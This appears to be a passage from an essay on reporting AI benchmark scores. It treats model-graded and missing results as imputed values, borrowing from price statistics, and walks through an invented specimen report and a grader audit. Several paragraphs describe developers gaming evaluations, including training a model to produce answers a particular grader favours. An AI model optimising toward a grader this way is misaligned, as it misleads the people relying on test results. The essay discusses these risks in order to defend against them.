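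Calculating results under alternative imputation rules shows whether the choice of rule affects the result. Lamboray and colleagues give an example with hotel prices that nobody could collect in April 2020. Imputing the missing prices from the monthly change in all other prices makes hotels appear 8.5% cheaper than a year earlier, because it leaves out the usual Easter rise. Two methods that preserve the seasonal pattern make them appear 1% and 3% more expensive.

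Scoring rules can matter as much as rules for missing values. OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer per question. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's developer required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Finally, evaluators need a revision policy. Eurostat generally avoids revising its index because pensions, wages and bonds depend on it. Instead, it required imputation methods that correct themselves when price collection resumes. A benchmark score has no later observation to correct it, so evaluators have to regrade answers themselves. They should publish any revised score under a new version number and keep the old score visible. They should also say in advance what will trigger a revision, such as a correction of more than one percentage point.

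### A specimen report

In this invented example, a test has 1,000 equally weighted tasks, and 40 runs crashed. The evaluator's rule was to repeat a crashed run once and, if it crashed again, to give the task the average pass rate of its category.

| Flag | Source of the verdict | Tasks | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Program's tests | 600 | 450 |
| H | Human reviewers | 100 | 70 |
| G | Model grader | 260 | 208 |
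| M | Missing run, filled in by rule | 40 | 28 |
| | All | 1,000 | 756 |

The published summary could then look like this:

| Field | Entry in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Score | 75.6% |
| Score on observed items (P and H) | 74.3% (520 of 700) |
| Imputed share of items (G and M) | 30% (300 of 1,000) |
| Gain over the previous model | 5.0 points, of which 3.5 come from imputed results |
| Score if missing runs count as failures | 72.8% |
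| Score if missing runs are left out | 75.8% |
| Score if all imputed results are failures or all are passes | 52.0% to 82.0% |
| Answer keys for G tasks | Written by one expert and checked by another |
| Grader | Name, version and full instructions |
| Human check of the grader | None yet; audit planned |
| Rule for missing runs | Published before testing, no exceptions made |
| Revisions | None |

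The rule for missing runs changes the score by at most three points, so the grader's 260 verdicts are the larger source of uncertainty. Eurostat's rule would not flag this score, because less than half of it is imputed, but it would flag a separate score for a category such as medical advice if the model grader had judged most of the answers in that category.

### An audit step by step

An audit of the specimen's model grader could proceed as follows:

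1. The evaluator gives an outside auditor the list of tasks with their flags, the tested model's answers and the grader's logs. The auditor draws the sample, so that the developer cannot choose easy cases.
2. The auditor separates the 260 tasks into 60 borderline ones, with a rubric score within ten points of the pass mark, and 200 clear ones. From these, the auditor randomly selects 30 borderline and 40 clear tasks. Borderline cases get extra checks because errors are more likely there.
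3. Two experts independently regrade each answer. They do not know which model wrote it, what the grader decided or why the auditor selected it. A third expert settles disagreements, or records that the answer has no agreed verdict.
4. The auditor counts wrong passes and wrong failures in each group and scales them up to the whole group.
5. The developer can comment on the findings but not block them. The evaluator then publishes the corrected score beside the original, with a list of every verdict that changed.

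Reed and colleagues assessed the three model reports in a similar way. Two analysts judged most evaluations independently, all three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies' safety teams could object before publication.

Suppose the experts find these errors:

| | Tasks | Regraded | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Estimated change in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 60 | 30 | 6 | 3 | −6 |
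| Clear | 200 | 40 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| All | 260 | 70 | 8 | 4 | −11 |

Each regraded borderline task represents two tasks, and each clear one represents five. The grader's estimated error rate is therefore (9 × 2 + 3 × 5) / 260, or 13%. Dividing the 12 errors by the 70 regraded tasks would give 17%, which is too high because borderline tasks are overrepresented in the sample.

The correction removes 11 passes and lowers the score from 75.6% to 74.5%. If the developer needs 75% to release the model, this could change the decision. But the correction has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the audit is not precise enough to tell whether the score is above or below 75%. Only 190 graded tasks are left, so it would be sensible for the experts to regrade those too.

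The auditor should also compare error rates across languages, task lengths and tested models, since a grader can be accurate overall but inaccurate in one of these groups. Error rates estimated from only a few verdicts are uncertain. If the experts find no errors in ten randomly chosen verdicts from a group, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The sample should also include a few program-checked tasks, because a program's tests can be wrong.

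### Where the comparison with prices breaks down

When a bread price is missing, the bread usually had a price that nobody recorded. Many unchecked verdicts are similar. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whether or not anyone checks it. But experts may disagree about whether a reply to a distressed user was good enough, even after a long discussion. In that case there is no true value to impute, and a grader's "error rate" only measures how often it disagrees with a particular panel.

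Price statisticians also have to impute missing values. Lamboray and colleagues distinguish between products that people still bought while nobody could collect the price, and products that nobody could buy at all. Where hairdressers had to close in April 2020, for example, a haircut had no price that month, but statisticians imputed one because the index needed a value for every category. They used different methods for the two kinds of missing price.

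Evaluators could make the same distinction by reporting answers without an agreed verdict as a separate group and showing how the reviewers split on them. Dropping these answers hides the disagreement. In one of STREAM's invented examples of good reporting, the graders exclude 7% of responses because they cannot agree, so the remaining 93% look more clear-cut than the full test was.

A second difference is that the BLS doesn't sell the goods whose prices it measures, while AI developers often test their own models and choose the graders. Outside checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

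Developers can also influence the imputation itself, by training a model to write answers that a particular grader likes. Evaluators therefore need stronger safeguards than price statisticians do, since a baker has no reason to price bread to suit the BLS's methods. An outside body can hold the human labels and some of the test questions so that developers cannot train on them. STREAM lets developers keep dangerous details out of a public report if an independent party has seen them and attests to this in the report. ISED asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer.

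### Cost, gaming and the word "imputed"

Expert grading is slow and expensive, as RAND, a US research organisation, notes in its work on model graders. If each regrade in the specimen audit takes 15 minutes, two experts need 35 hours between them for the 70 tasks. Long agent tasks would take far longer. The time and expense justify checking a sample instead of everything, but not leaving out the flags. The evaluator's software already records whether a program or a model issued each verdict, so flags, companion scores and alternative rules need little extra work. McCaslin and colleagues likewise found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria.

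The more serious objection is that if readers reward a low imputed share, developers can game it by dropping tasks that only people or models can grade. The International Network warns that automation creates "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". In the specimen, dropping all 300 imputed tasks would cut the share from 30% to zero and barely change the score, but the test would no longer measure the abilities those tasks covered. Regulators and buyers should therefore not set a maximum imputed share, and evaluators should list the tasks they remove between versions.

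Developers could also game the flags. A reviewer who sees the model grader's verdict and clicks "approve" has not judged the answer independently, so that task should keep its G flag. An auditor can check the logs for this. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming, while McCaslin and colleagues avoided vague questions because developers could answer them without giving useful information. A short list of precise fields with room for explanation seems a reasonable compromise.

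Some readers will take "imputed" to mean "invented". Even a correct percentage can mislead, as the CPI's 36% did. Kouvavas and colleagues reduced this risk by explaining what had replaced the missing prices. Evaluators can do the same by using plain words in the main text, keeping the technical term for the notes, and giving the error rate along with the share. For the specimen, they could write, "A language model graded 260 of the 1,000 tasks, and experts would probably reverse about 13% of its verdicts."
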